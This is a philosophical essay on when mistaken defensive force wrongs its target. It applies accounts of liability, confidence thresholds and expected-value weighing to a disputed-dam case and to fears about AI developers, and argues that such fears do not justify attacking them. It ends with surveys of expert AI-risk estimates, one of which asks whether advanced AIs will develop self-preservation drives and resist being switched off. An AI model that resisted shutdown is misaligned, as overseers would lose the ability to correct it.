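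She also considers a variation on Testimony, in which the source tells Dignitary that she must defend herself or die if Alishan approaches to shake hands. He does approach, and Dignitary defends herself, but she still wrongs him. He has no reason to think that a handshake signals aggression, and a private warning to Dignitary can't make it do so.

### What a mistaken defender owes and who may resist her

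The accounts of liability mostly agree that Dahlia owes Alex nothing and that he may not fight back. They disagree more about innocent targets, such as Alishan or the murderer's twin in Mistake.

On McMahan's responsibility account, the homeowner who takes aim at the twin becomes liable herself, though she is blameless. She knew she might be mistaken and chose to act, so fairness requires that she, rather than the twin, bear the harm. He makes an exception where the target is fully responsible for seeming to be a threat. In *Mortal Mistakes*, Christie (2022) doubts that self-defence is enough like gambling to support this reasoning. Gamblers choose to play, but only a pacifist can avoid ever risking a mistaken defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a version in which the homeowner has evidence that the man will murder her child. She seems required to act, so it is odd to say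 she took an optional risk.

Neither objection helps Ana much at the dam. She has time and other options, and nobody requires her to injure anyone. If she did so anyway, she would be choosing to gamble with the gatekeeper's safety.

On Quong's *moral status account*, a defender is liable if her act is permissible on her evidence only on the assumption that someone lacks a right which that person in fact has. The homeowner is liable because the shot is permissible on the evidence only if the twin has lost his right not to be killed, and he has not lost it. McMahan's careful driver is not liable, because her permission to drive did not depend on pedestrians having lost any rights.

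The account has a strange result for contested threats. Suppose that Ana is wrong about the slope. If her evidence was that the gatekeeper knew of the danger and was therefore liable, Quong's account makes her liable to defensive force. If she instead accepted that he had kept all his rights, but her evidence gave her a lesser-evil justification for injuring him, she isn't liable, even though his injury is the same and there was no danger in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2026 article by David Clark that criticises the account for excluding such lesser-evil mistakes. Clark also thinks that people can become liable through mistakes about whether their actions endanger anyone. The exclusion of lesser-evil mistakes matters especially when experts disagree about a threat, because the targets are often not clearly liable, and a defender then has to appeal to the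 lesser evil. Quong could still let the gatekeeper protect himself, because Quong thinks that people may give their own safety extra weight, but that reason wouldn't cover a stranger who came to help.

Christie prefers the *culpability account*, on which only a blameworthy threatener is liable. A blameless homeowner therefore isn't liable, though the twin may perhaps save himself for the reason just given. Compensation is a separate matter, since many countries' laws make people pay for some harms they cause without fault. Christie also questions whether the homeowner is blameless. Most people who had heard that a killer was nearby would keep the door shut, and a visual match with a description is weak grounds for attacking an unarmed caller.

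The accounts have these implications for Dignitary's mistake about Alishan:

| Account | Does she owe him compensation? | May he resist? | May a bystander help him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolinger's signalling norm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| McMahan's responsibility account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quong's moral status account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Culpability account, as Christie defends it | Possibly, as in law | Probably | Doubtful |

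Clark's 2025 article on mistaken defence concerns people more like Alex, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun. Clark holds that the bluffer keeps his right not to be harmed but loses the protections that usually come with it, so he can't complain, claim compensation, fight back or call on others to defend him. A right without any of these protects its holder very little, but it might still explain why Dahlia should regret what she did, even though Alex has no standing to reproach her. Alishan neither bluffed nor attempted anything, so Clark's account gives no reason to think that he loses any of those protections.

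### When the police are mistaken

Police officers may have only a moment to decide whether someone is a threat. Page (2023), in *Defensive Killing by Police*, discusses people who have shown no clear intention to shoot but make a movement that could be the start of drawing a gun. An officer who waits to see what is in the person's hand is more likely to be killed. The paper distinguishes between encounters during a known violent crime, encounters with civilians who are behaving aggressively, and encounters with civilians who are not. Bolinger's conditions support treating these cases differently, because peaceful people can't easily avoid reaching into their pockets.

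According to the John Adams Institute, Page also compared five accounts of self-defence under uncertainty by applying them to an imaginary police shooting called Non-Compliance. She rejects two, the Priority of Beliefs Account and the Forbearance Account. She finds the other three plausible (Evidence Under Uncertainty, Hindsight, and Dividing the Risk) and argues that each exposes a different fault in American law on lethal force.

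In *Reparations for Police Killings*, Page argues that officials should compensate and apologise to the family whenever the person killed was not liable, even when the officer's mistake was blameless. Page sets the payment at roughly what the family would get by winning a wrongful death lawsuit, and wants officials to discuss further redress with them. The public authorities pay, which spreads the cost of the error over many people. A private defender has no institution to pay for her mistakes, and if Ana disabled the gatekeeper for life, she probably couldn't pay what she owed him.

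A right to compensation doesn't imply a right to resist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, homeowners are entitled to compensation when their houses are demolished for a new road, but that doesn't mean they may stop the demolition by force. Similarly, a city could owe someone compensation for a police officer's mistake even though that person was not allowed to fight back.

### Developers who warn about their own work

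Someone who concludes that AI developers are about to cause a catastrophe is in much the same position as Dignitary. Her belief rests on other people's forecasts and arguments, and the developers have made no threatening move towards her. Her evidence is also worse than Dignitary's, because her sources contradict one another. If she harmed a developer and the danger turned out not to exist, she would wrong him even if her belief had been rational. Going to work at an AI company, like offering to shake hands, doesn't become a signal of aggression because someone else has given a warning.

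Some developers, however, say themselves that their work could be catastrophic, like the safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%. There is a serious argument that this changes the case:

1. Alishan did nothing to suggest that he was dangerous, but the developer has described the danger himself, in public.
2. He could have avoided doing so by keeping quiet or by leaving the industry.
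3. He also shows that he understands the risk. The philosopher Michael Otsuka holds that people are morally responsible for a threat if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware that what they are doing is dangerous.
4. McMahan considers even his careful driver liable, although the risk she took was tiny. A developer who accepts a 10% chance of killing everyone has much less excuse.
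5. So others may treat him as an aggressor.

The appeal to responsibility is the best part of this argument, but it applies only if the danger is real. McMahan's driver is liable because her car is in fact heading for a pedestrian. If the developer's work endangers nobody, his belief that it might doesn't make him a threat. His statement could protect a mistaken defender only by signalling aggression, which it does poorly.

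A signal has to distinguish aggressors from other people reasonably well. Academics who have never built an AI system can give the same risk estimate as a developer, and a reckless developer has good reason to say nothing. In Quong's case Albert's Bluff, a man points an unloaded gun at a woman and tells her he is going to kill her. He is announcing an intention, whereas a developer who gives a 10% estimate is describing a risk, often to get others to reduce it.

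The publicity condition also fails, because it is not common knowledge that publishing a risk estimate exposes the speaker to violence. A small group might adopt that rule among themselves, but developers would have no reason to know about it and no duty to follow it.

The burdens condition is more complicated because a developer who both warns about AI and builds it could stop doing either one. If honest warnings invited attack, the people who know most about the danger would learn to hide it, and the least candid developers would be the safest. That would repeat the unfairness that Bolinger's norm is supposed to correct, and it would deprive everyone else of evidence about the threat. As for building, Bolinger says that nobody can demand that people give up a permissible project that is central to how they see themselves, but she excludes projects that involve violating other people's rights.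 Someone alarmed about AI will reply that building it does violate other people's rights. Whether that is true depends largely on the disputed danger, so the burdens condition doesn't settle whether developers must stop building, though it counts strongly against penalizing them for speaking.

Even with a good signal, a defender may use force only if she has no reasonable way to get better evidence. Dahlia had no time to question Alex, but someone alarmed by a published estimate can ask what the speaker meant, study the reasons behind the estimate and read the experts who disagree. Their disagreement may also weaken the evidence his statement seemed to provide.

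A surgeon doesn't threaten a patient by telling her that an operation carries a 10% risk of death, and she can refuse the operation. Defenders of the developers might compare them to the surgeon, but most people have no such say over AI, which gives them a real complaint. Even so, if the manager of Ana's dam announced a 10% chance of drowning the village, a court could use his statement to stop the filling without deciding that anyone was entitled to attack him.

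The work's legality should also make a defender hesitate, though it doesn't prove the work is safe. Brennan, in *Is Belief In the Moral Parity Thesis Dangerous*, argues that government agents have no special immunity from defensive force, and that a defender needs only a reasonable belief, not certainty. Yet he thinks a passer-by who sees what looks like a police officer about to execute someone should hold back until she knows more, because officers so rarely murder people. A developer's legal permission is weaker evidence than that, since lawmakers may not understand a new technology, but it is some evidence that he isn't an aggressor.

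Finally, a statement can be a signal only from the person who makes it. If a chief executive says in a speech that AI might destroy humanity, an engineer at the company has signalled nothing, even if he heard it and came to work the next day. A defender who attacked the engineer because of the speech would be relying on testimony about him, as Dignitary relied on testimony about Alishan.

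## How sure a defender must be

Dignitary's source was right 99 times in 100, yet she wronged Alishan by acting on the tip. Strong evidence therefore does not always entitle a defender to use force. A defender who is mostly guessing has an even weaker case, so defenders must meet some minimum standard, and philosophers have proposed three kinds. One sets a fixed level of confidence, as criminal courts do. Another weighs the probability of a threat against the harm a mistake would cause. The strictest permits force only when the defender knows the threat is real.

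### A fixed level of confidence

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim her *credence* and measure it from 0 to 1. Under a threshold rule, Ana may injure the gatekeeper only if her credence that he is liable exceeds a set figure. Courts rarely put a number on proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but suppose it means a credence of 0.9.

Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to harm the innocent needs a rule for how likely the harm must be before an act is wrong. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that if any chance of harm were enough, people could do almost nothing, since almost every act carries some such chance. A rule that required certainty would rarely apply, because people are almost never certain. The obvious compromise is a threshold somewhere in between.

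Ana fails the 90% test because she is only 60% sure that the slope will fail. Even being 95% sure about the slope wouldn't be enough if she were only 80% sure that a gatekeeper in his position would be liable, because her credence in his liability would then be 76% (0.95 × 0.8).

A threshold of exactly 90% seems arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney gives the example of a man who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It is hard to believe that he is permitted to go to the game if there is a 27% chance that he promised, but strictly forbidden to go if the chance is 28%. Lawmakers have good practical reasons for drawing arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, but those reasons don't explain why a person's right against injury should stop protecting him at one particular probability.

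The criminal standard also suits courts better than defenders. A jury that acquits because of a 15% doubt may free a criminal, but the police can watch him and perhaps arrest him again, whereas a defender who holds back because of the same doubt may fail to prevent a murder. Lazar (2018, *In dubious battle*) considers a threshold for killing modelled on "beyond reasonable doubt" and concludes that it "faces insurmountable obstacles".

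### Acceptable risks that add up

Frank Jackson, who devised the drug case, and Michael Smith raised a more technical problem in their 2006 paper *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their Two Skiers case, two people are skiing down separate paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. She believes she ought to kill skiers who are doing this on purpose but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. She can't tell which kind either skier is.

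Suppose a defender tolerates a 10% risk of killing an innocent person, and each of two skiers independently has a 6% chance of being innocent. She may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%.

The natural reply is to judge each shot separately, which allows the marksman to kill the two skiers with two bullets. Jackson and Smith then imagine that she is good enough to kill both with one bullet. The rule forbids this because it is a single act with an 11.6% risk.

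The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a reply by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who apply the threshold to each potential victim rather than to each act. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because neither faces more than a 6% risk of being wronged. Huemer objected that this favours spreading risk over many people. If 20 skiers each had a 6% chance of being innocent, the marksman would be allowed to shoot them all, with a 71% chance of killing at least one innocent person, but not to shoot a lone skier with an 11% chance of being innocent.

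Tarsney solves this by counting choices instead of bullets. A marksman who can decide separately about each skier makes two choices, even if she carries them out with one pull of the trigger. Oddly, if her only options are to shoot both or neither, she has one choice, with a risk of 11.6%, and must let 20 people die. She would be permitted to shoot the same two skiers if she could also have spared one of them.

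Tarsney admits that this is a real drawback but argues that absolutists can't avoid a similar one. Imagine 1,000 acts, each of which saves ten people and carries a 1% risk of killing an innocent person. If each act is permissible, it seems permissible to do all of them, and then to do them all at once by pressing a single button. Pressing the button will kill ten innocent people on average and will almost certainly kill at least one. It is hard to see how that could be permissible if killing exactly ten to save the same 10,000 is absolutely forbidden.

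The combination problem is most serious for people who think the prohibition has no exceptions. Others already accept some risk of harming innocent people. Huemer points out that any court system that convicts on less than certainty will almost certainly punish some innocent people, and few conclude that there should be no courts. But a defender who meets the threshold for each act has not shown that her whole campaign is well supported. If she attacks ten people and each has an independent 6% chance of being innocent, the chance that she harms at least one innocent person is 46%.

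Mistakes about contested threats are usually correlated. If ten gatekeepers were all filling the reservoir at one dam, and the slope was sound, all ten would be harmless. A defender who was 94% sure of her theory and acted against all ten would have a 6% chance of injuring ten harmless people. If the mistakes were independent, she would instead have a 46% chance of injuring at least one. The average number of innocent victims is 0.6 either way.

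### Weighing the chances

Lazar thinks that decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, is more promising than thresholds. Its standard rule, which favoured drug A in Jackson's case, is to choose the option with the highest expected value. *Deontologists*, who believe that duties and rights sometimes forbid bringing about the best outcome, have often distrusted this rule because it looks like a way of pursuing the best outcome. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar replies that the numbers need only measure how strongly moral reasons support or oppose each outcome. A deontologist can therefore count killing an innocent person as much worse than failing to save one.

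An illustrative model shows how the weighing might work. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a liable attacker and not an innocent person. Let *G* be the good of stopping a real threat, *L* the cost of harming a liable person and *W* the cost of harming an innocent one. If the defender acts, she achieves *G* − *L* with probability *p*, and incurs *W* with probability 1 − *p*. Doing nothing counts as zero. So the model favours acting when

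*p*(*G* − *L*) > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*G* − *L* + *W*).

Suppose *L* is 1 and *W* is 30. If *G* is 10, the defender must be more than 77% sure that the target is a liable attacker. This seems a sensible threshold for killing if a *G* of 10 represents saving one life. It also reflects a strong right, since killing an innocent person counts three times as heavily as saving someone. But the threshold drops to 23% when *G* is 100 and to 3% when *G* is 1,000.

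At the dam, 500 lives are at stake, so *G* is 5,000 and the threshold for killing the gatekeeper is 0.6%. The threshold is almost the same if he would be innocent even in a real disaster. In that case *p* is just the probability of the disaster, and it must exceed *W*/*G*, again 0.6%, because the defender incurs *W* whether or not the disaster is real. Bruno, the engineer who thinks the slope is safe, estimates 2%. That is more than three times the threshold, so the model favours killing the gatekeeper even on Bruno's estimate.

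If the threat is human extinction, counting eight billion lives at 10 points each lowers the required probability to about one in 2.7 billion. Almost any fear would meet that standard, including fears that contradict each other. Someone convinced that advanced AI will kill everyone could use the formula to justify attacking developers, and someone convinced that only advanced AI can prevent extinction from another cause could use it to justify attacking people who campaign against AI. Under this formula, anyone can almost remove the need for evidence by claiming that the stakes are enormous.

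Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017) suggests one adjustment. In its example, a demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, the building has been checked and there is a 1% chance that someone is inside. In the other, she hears a voice, which might be a television, and the chance is 80%. Lazar argues that the second killing wrongs the man more gravely, though he dies in both. By going ahead at 80%, Allie treats avoiding an innocent person's death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the site, whereas at 1% she could still value it at up to 100 times the profit. The riskier act also makes the man's survival depend more on luck.

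If Lazar is right, *W* should rise as the defender's evidence gets weaker. But when the stakes are extreme, only a huge adjustment would matter. Doubling *W* to 60 raises the threshold at *G* = 1,000 from 3% to only about 6%.

Other deontologists object to multiplying values by probabilities at all. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) describes a driver who is carrying food to a famine and could save days by crossing farmland where children often play out of the driver's sight. Tenenbaum thinks the driver may not cross, but should if it is harvest time and a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. A believer in expected values would explain both verdicts by multiplying the harm to the children by its probability. Tenenbaum argues that this makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of something as possible, like an investor, but that duties govern what people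 intentionally do. On his view, a change in the risk changes what kind of act it is. Injuring a man who may well be harmless would be a different kind of act from injuring an attacker, so Ana couldn't evaluate it as injuring an attacker and then discount for the chance that he is harmless.

Lazar himself rejects the most familiar argument for following expected values, that doing so produces the best results in the long run. A deontologist can't justify harming one person because such decisions turn out well on average. Tenenbaum's account avoids the absurd results about extinction but gives Ana no figure to use, and some of its verdicts will be as hard to defend as a threshold is.

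### How far high stakes can lower the bar

The model assumes that force is sure to stop the threat. Dropping that assumption raises the bar without changing the model's ethics. If force works only with probability *s*, the expected good is *sG*, and the bar becomes *W* / (*sG* − *L* + *W*). With *G* at 1,000 and a 1% chance of success, *sG* is 10, and the bar is back at 77%. With a 0.1% chance, *sG* is 1, which only offsets the harm to a liable person, so no level of confidence would be enough. The chance that force makes matters worse also counts against using it.

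This limit matters much more for AI, which has many developers, than for a dam with one gatekeeper. But it doesn't hold in principle, because a large enough *G* would make up for even a tiny *s*.

A stricter approach caps the value of good consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points in total, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Saving any number of lives could then justify at most a 10% risk of killing an innocent person. In the defender's model, killing someone does good only if the threat is real, so with these figures the defender must be at least about 91% sure that it is, however high the stakes.

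The cap implies that saving one more person counts for less when others are already safe, which is hard to justify to that person. Near the cap, a slightly better chance of saving a fixed number of people would also outweigh a slightly lower chance of saving any larger number. A simpler remedy would be to ignore very small probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that small risks add up over time and that the cut-off would be arbitrary. Ignoring small probabilities also wouldn't help with AI, because informed people give estimates such as 10%, which is too high to count as negligible.

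Tarsney derives a limit from a weaker principle than expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the man with the tickets promised to help his friend. He would get 20 points of enjoyment from the game and 5 from painting. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise outranks any amount of enjoyment and that breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom.

| | He promised (50%) | He didn't promise (50%) |
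|---|---|---|
| He paints | Better than any enjoyment | 5 |
| He goes to the game | Worse than any boredom | 20 |

Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Each has a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting can be worth more. So painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists say that painting *stochastically dominates* the game, and it would be hard to give any reason for choosing the game. If the chance of a promise falls to 49%, the game becomes more likely than painting to be worth at least 20 (51% against 49%), and the argument no longer applies.

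In simple cases, then, someone who believes in an absolute duty must think it more likely than not that her act won't violate it. High stakes can't lower this threshold, which would be the same even if the game were worth 20 million points. Tarsney presents the threshold as a minimum and agrees that a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent.

The argument makes two questionable assumptions when applied to defence. It ranks doing one's duty above every other good, which is more natural for keeping a promise than for leaving a stranger alone. It also assumes that saving 500 people cannot outweigh one man's right not to be hurt, so it has no force for those who think it can. If Ana accepts both assumptions, she falls short of what the argument requires even on her own estimate. With a 60% chance that the slope will fail and an 80% chance that the gatekeeper would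 then be liable, the chance that injuring him violates no duty is 48%.

### What soldiers must believe about a target

The same problem arises in the laws of war, since soldiers often can't tell whether a person is a combatant or a civilian. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and killing someone counts as worse than failing to save someone. If the target poses no immediate threat, the soldier almost always needs conclusive reason to believe that he is a combatant. Haque rejects the common view that the required certainty depends entirely on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations, because it would sometimes allow soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably civilians.

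This combination is more convincing than weighing alone. High stakes can still make a difference, but they can't justify killing a person who is probably innocent. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, agrees that there should be a minimum but prefers to define it as a preponderance of the evidence, partly because it is awkward for permission to depend on what a soldier happens to believe. Ferzan also argues that once the minimum is met, counting killing as worse than letting die is double-counting.

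Governments also disagree about how much doubt should rule out an attack. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which 174 states have joined, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". According to Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the Netherlands applies this rule to any uncertainty, while France and the United Kingdom apply it only to substantial doubt and don't let it override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the amount of doubt that rules out an attack depends on the circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, and its 2015 military manual rejected any presumption of civilian status. But according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they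 are military targets.

The Just Security article also shows how easily people can mistake suspicion for evidence. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. The coalition had 95 minutes of drone footage, which showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. Analysts took this as a sign that the Islamic State was controlling access. The absence of weapons didn't surprise them, because the group tended to hide its weapons. But men open gates at ordinary houses too, and evidence that fits both possibilities equally well can't help anyone decide between them. Ana would make the same mistake if she took cracks in the slope as proof that it was moving and the absence of cracks as proof that the movement was deep.

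Haque's minimum and Ferzan's both help with the dam case, though neither was written for engineers. Ana's 60% estimate about the slope is a bare preponderance. Once she factors in her doubts about the gatekeeper's liability, the combined probability falls below half, even before she makes any allowance for Bruno's estimate. The gatekeeper also seems more like a target who poses no immediate threat than one who does, and Ana's reasons for thinking him liable are far from conclusive.

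### Requiring knowledge

Uwe Steinhoff holds that a defender is justified only if she knows that the conditions for using force are met. The argument in Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Morality has to guide people's actions.
2. A morality that protects the innocent can't leave it to luck whether defenders violate their rights. So a defender must take reasonable precautions, which means having a justified belief that she is stopping an attack and needs to use this much force.
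3. Whether there is an attack is a question of fact. Harming an innocent person because of a reasonable mistake still violates his rights, so it is unjustified unless it is the lesser evil.
4. So the defender's belief must be both justified and true, which Steinhoff equates with knowledge.

Steinhoff uses the requirement to solve a puzzle about necessity. If only the facts mattered, killing an attacker would almost never be necessary, because some perfectly aimed shot would have knocked the gun out of his hand. A war against a dictator would be unnecessary too, since a caller who knew all his secrets could frighten him into negotiating. But if defenders must know that the conditions are met, those conditions must be knowable. Necessity then requires only that the defender use the mildest safe method that a reasonable person in her position could identify. Ana does no wrong by failing to guess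 a sentence that would persuade the gatekeeper to disobey his orders, even if one exists.

The third step raises a problem for the first. Someone with a justified true belief and someone with a justified false one may have the same evidence, and each can only try to make sure her belief is justified. Requiring the belief to be true as well gives neither of them more guidance. The requirement helps explain why the victim of a mistake has a complaint, but a fact-relative account of his rights explains that just as well.

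Most philosophers also think that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, because of a paper Edmund Gettier published in 1963. Suppose that Dignitary's source has confused Alishan with somebody else, but Alishan happens to be planning to kill her. Her belief is true and justified, yet she is right only by luck. Her belief satisfies Steinhoff's definition, but most philosophers would deny that she knows.

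In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defended a more general rule, roughly that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. In one of their examples, someone sells her lottery ticket for a penny before the draw because she reasons that it will lose. The ticket almost certainly will lose, but she has reasoned badly because she doesn't know that it will.

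The rule seems too demanding when applied strictly to defence. Suppose a man with a knife is climbing through a child's window at night, and the child's mother thinks there is an 80% chance that he is an attacker and a 20% chance that he is a drunk neighbour at the wrong house. She doesn't know that he is an attacker, but few people would tell her to wait until she does. Defenders of the rule can say that she acts on her knowledge that he is very probably an attacker. That is a sensible answer, but she still has to decide how high a probability is enough, which is the problem that thresholds and weighing were supposed to solve. They could also say that she acts wrongly but has an excellent excuse. But it would be strange to call her act wrong if a conscientious person with her evidence would do the same.

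It is more reasonable to require knowledge from someone who has time to investigate. Ana can drill another borehole, but the mother can't find out more before the man is inside.

### When the evidence is only a statistic

The knowledge requirement is most plausible when a defender's evidence is about a group rather than the target himself. Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* compares two reasons for thinking that a man called Alex is guilty. In one case, an eyewitness whose testimony is 80% likely to be accurate identifies him. In the other, he belongs to a group in which 80% of the members are guilty. The probability is the same in both cases, but concluding that he is guilty seems acceptable only in the first. Neither a credence threshold nor a formula that takes *p* as its only measure of the evidence can explain the difference.

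People who favour a knowledge standard can explain this by saying that the statistic leaves open the possibility that Alex is innocent, just as long odds leave open the possibility that a lottery ticket will win. Sarah Moss, for example, argues that legal proof requires knowledge, which a bare statistic usually can't provide. Bolinger suggests instead that how much support people need before taking something to be true depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, an article about trials, starts from the defendant and argues that the state owes people a settled concern not to harm them wrongly. If the state convicts people on statistics that leave their innocence open, even the innocent people it happens to spare are less secure.

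Statistics about race or class usually put the probability of an attack far below 80%. Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, replies to the claim that a group's crime figures can partly justify mistaken attacks on its members. Everyone belongs to many groups, and it is often unclear which group's figures should count. Even when this is clear, the figures rarely make an attack likely. If one in 10,000 encounters with strangers leads to a robbery, and the rate for some group is twice as high, an encounter with a member of that group still has only a one in 5,000 chance of leading to a robbery.

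Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* defends the unpopular view that courts should sometimes assign liability on statistics alone. Ross has in mind civil cases about negligence by drug companies and other industries, where it is clear that some firm in a group harmed the victims but not which one. If courts always insisted on evidence about the individual firm, the victims would get nothing. That is a good reason to make firms pay compensation, but it would be a poor reason to injure someone who works for one of them, because money can be paid back if the court was wrong and an injury can't be undone.

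This point applies to anyone who would harm a person because of where he works. Suppose 80% of a company's staff had knowingly hidden a danger. A defender who picked an employee at random would have an 80% chance of picking one of them, but would know nothing about what that person had done. In Disputed Dam, even if Ana had a record showing that most gatekeepers ignore safety warnings, she would know very little about whether this one had received any.

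### Whether anyone can know what experts dispute

Ana doesn't know that the slope will fail, because she puts the chance at only 60%. She still wouldn't know if Bruno agreed with her estimate. Many people who worry about AI are in the same position. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can't claim to know that it is coming, even if every expert agrees with the estimate.

The question is harder for someone who is sure. Suppose Ana firmly believes that the slope will fail and Bruno firmly believes that it will hold. Disagreement doesn't always rule out knowledge, or a single stubborn expert could deprive everyone else of it. In the Paralysis Case, you seem to know that your enemy plans to kill you, even though the police don't believe it, because you heard his confession and they didn't.

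Ana has no private evidence of that sort. In any dispute like hers with Bruno, exactly one of the two engineers is right, so if nothing else distinguishes the alarmed engineers from the calm ones, the alarmed engineers will be right about half the time. Ana may be right, but her belief would then be true by luck, much like a correct call of a coin toss. To know that the slope will fail, she needs an independent reason to think that she, rather than Bruno, has read the data correctly, such as an error in his calculations.

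Ana might find an error, perhaps that Bruno used the strength of dry clay for a slope that will soon be soaked. But if she can identify an error, she can usually show it to other people, including Bruno, the regulator and a judge. A better claim to knowledge therefore also gives her a better chance of stopping the filling without hurting anybody. Force becomes an option only if those people refuse to look at the error or don't have time to.

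Despite the dispute, Ana can also know that the chance of a collapse is at least 2%, since both engineers agree on that figure and Moss argues that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts. For a village of 500 people, that risk is more than enough to justify further tests, a slower filling and an evacuation plan, none of which requires anyone to decide whether the gatekeeper has lost his rights.

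## How far AI experts disagree about catastrophe

Ana and Bruno are both estimating the chance that one slope will fail during one filling, and neither puts it below 2%. AI researchers agree on less than that. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks an AI catastrophe is about 99% likely, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the chance is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates between these from other prominent AI researchers: 46% from Paul Christiano, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Many such estimates have no time limit, and "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A few well-known researchers' estimates also don't show how common each view is.

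### What surveys and forecasting panels have found

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The institute puts the same questions to *superforecasters*, people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

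| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the slow-progress figure for 2100 is alarming for an event that would kill about 800 million people. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause at 15%, so AI accounts for most of that risk.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Most forecasters therefore expect AI to do serious harm, but they disagree about whether the harm will ever reach hundreds of millions of people. Some expect early disasters to force governments to act before it does.

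A median can hide a wide range of opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts across all the questions in the panel's early rounds. It found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

An older and larger survey had similar results. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed 18,459 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar on three versions of the question and 10% on a fourth. The mean for extinction within 100 years was 14.4%, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Thousands of AI Authors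 on the Future of AI*, but the answers predate most of the systems that people now worry about.

Field tried to find out what explains such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at a major machine learning conference, and 111 replied (10%). They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
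|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups nearly agree that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, but they differ much more about whether people could still switch them off. Overall, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, while 43% thought the risks were overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have held both views, which are compatible because people can exaggerate a real danger.

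The survey has weaknesses. Nine in ten people who were emailed did not respond, and those with strong feelings about AI risk were probably the most likely to respond. The safety researchers' averages come from about ten people, most of whom Field reached through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

Perhaps the two sides disagree only because they haven't listened to each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to fix that. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

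The participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

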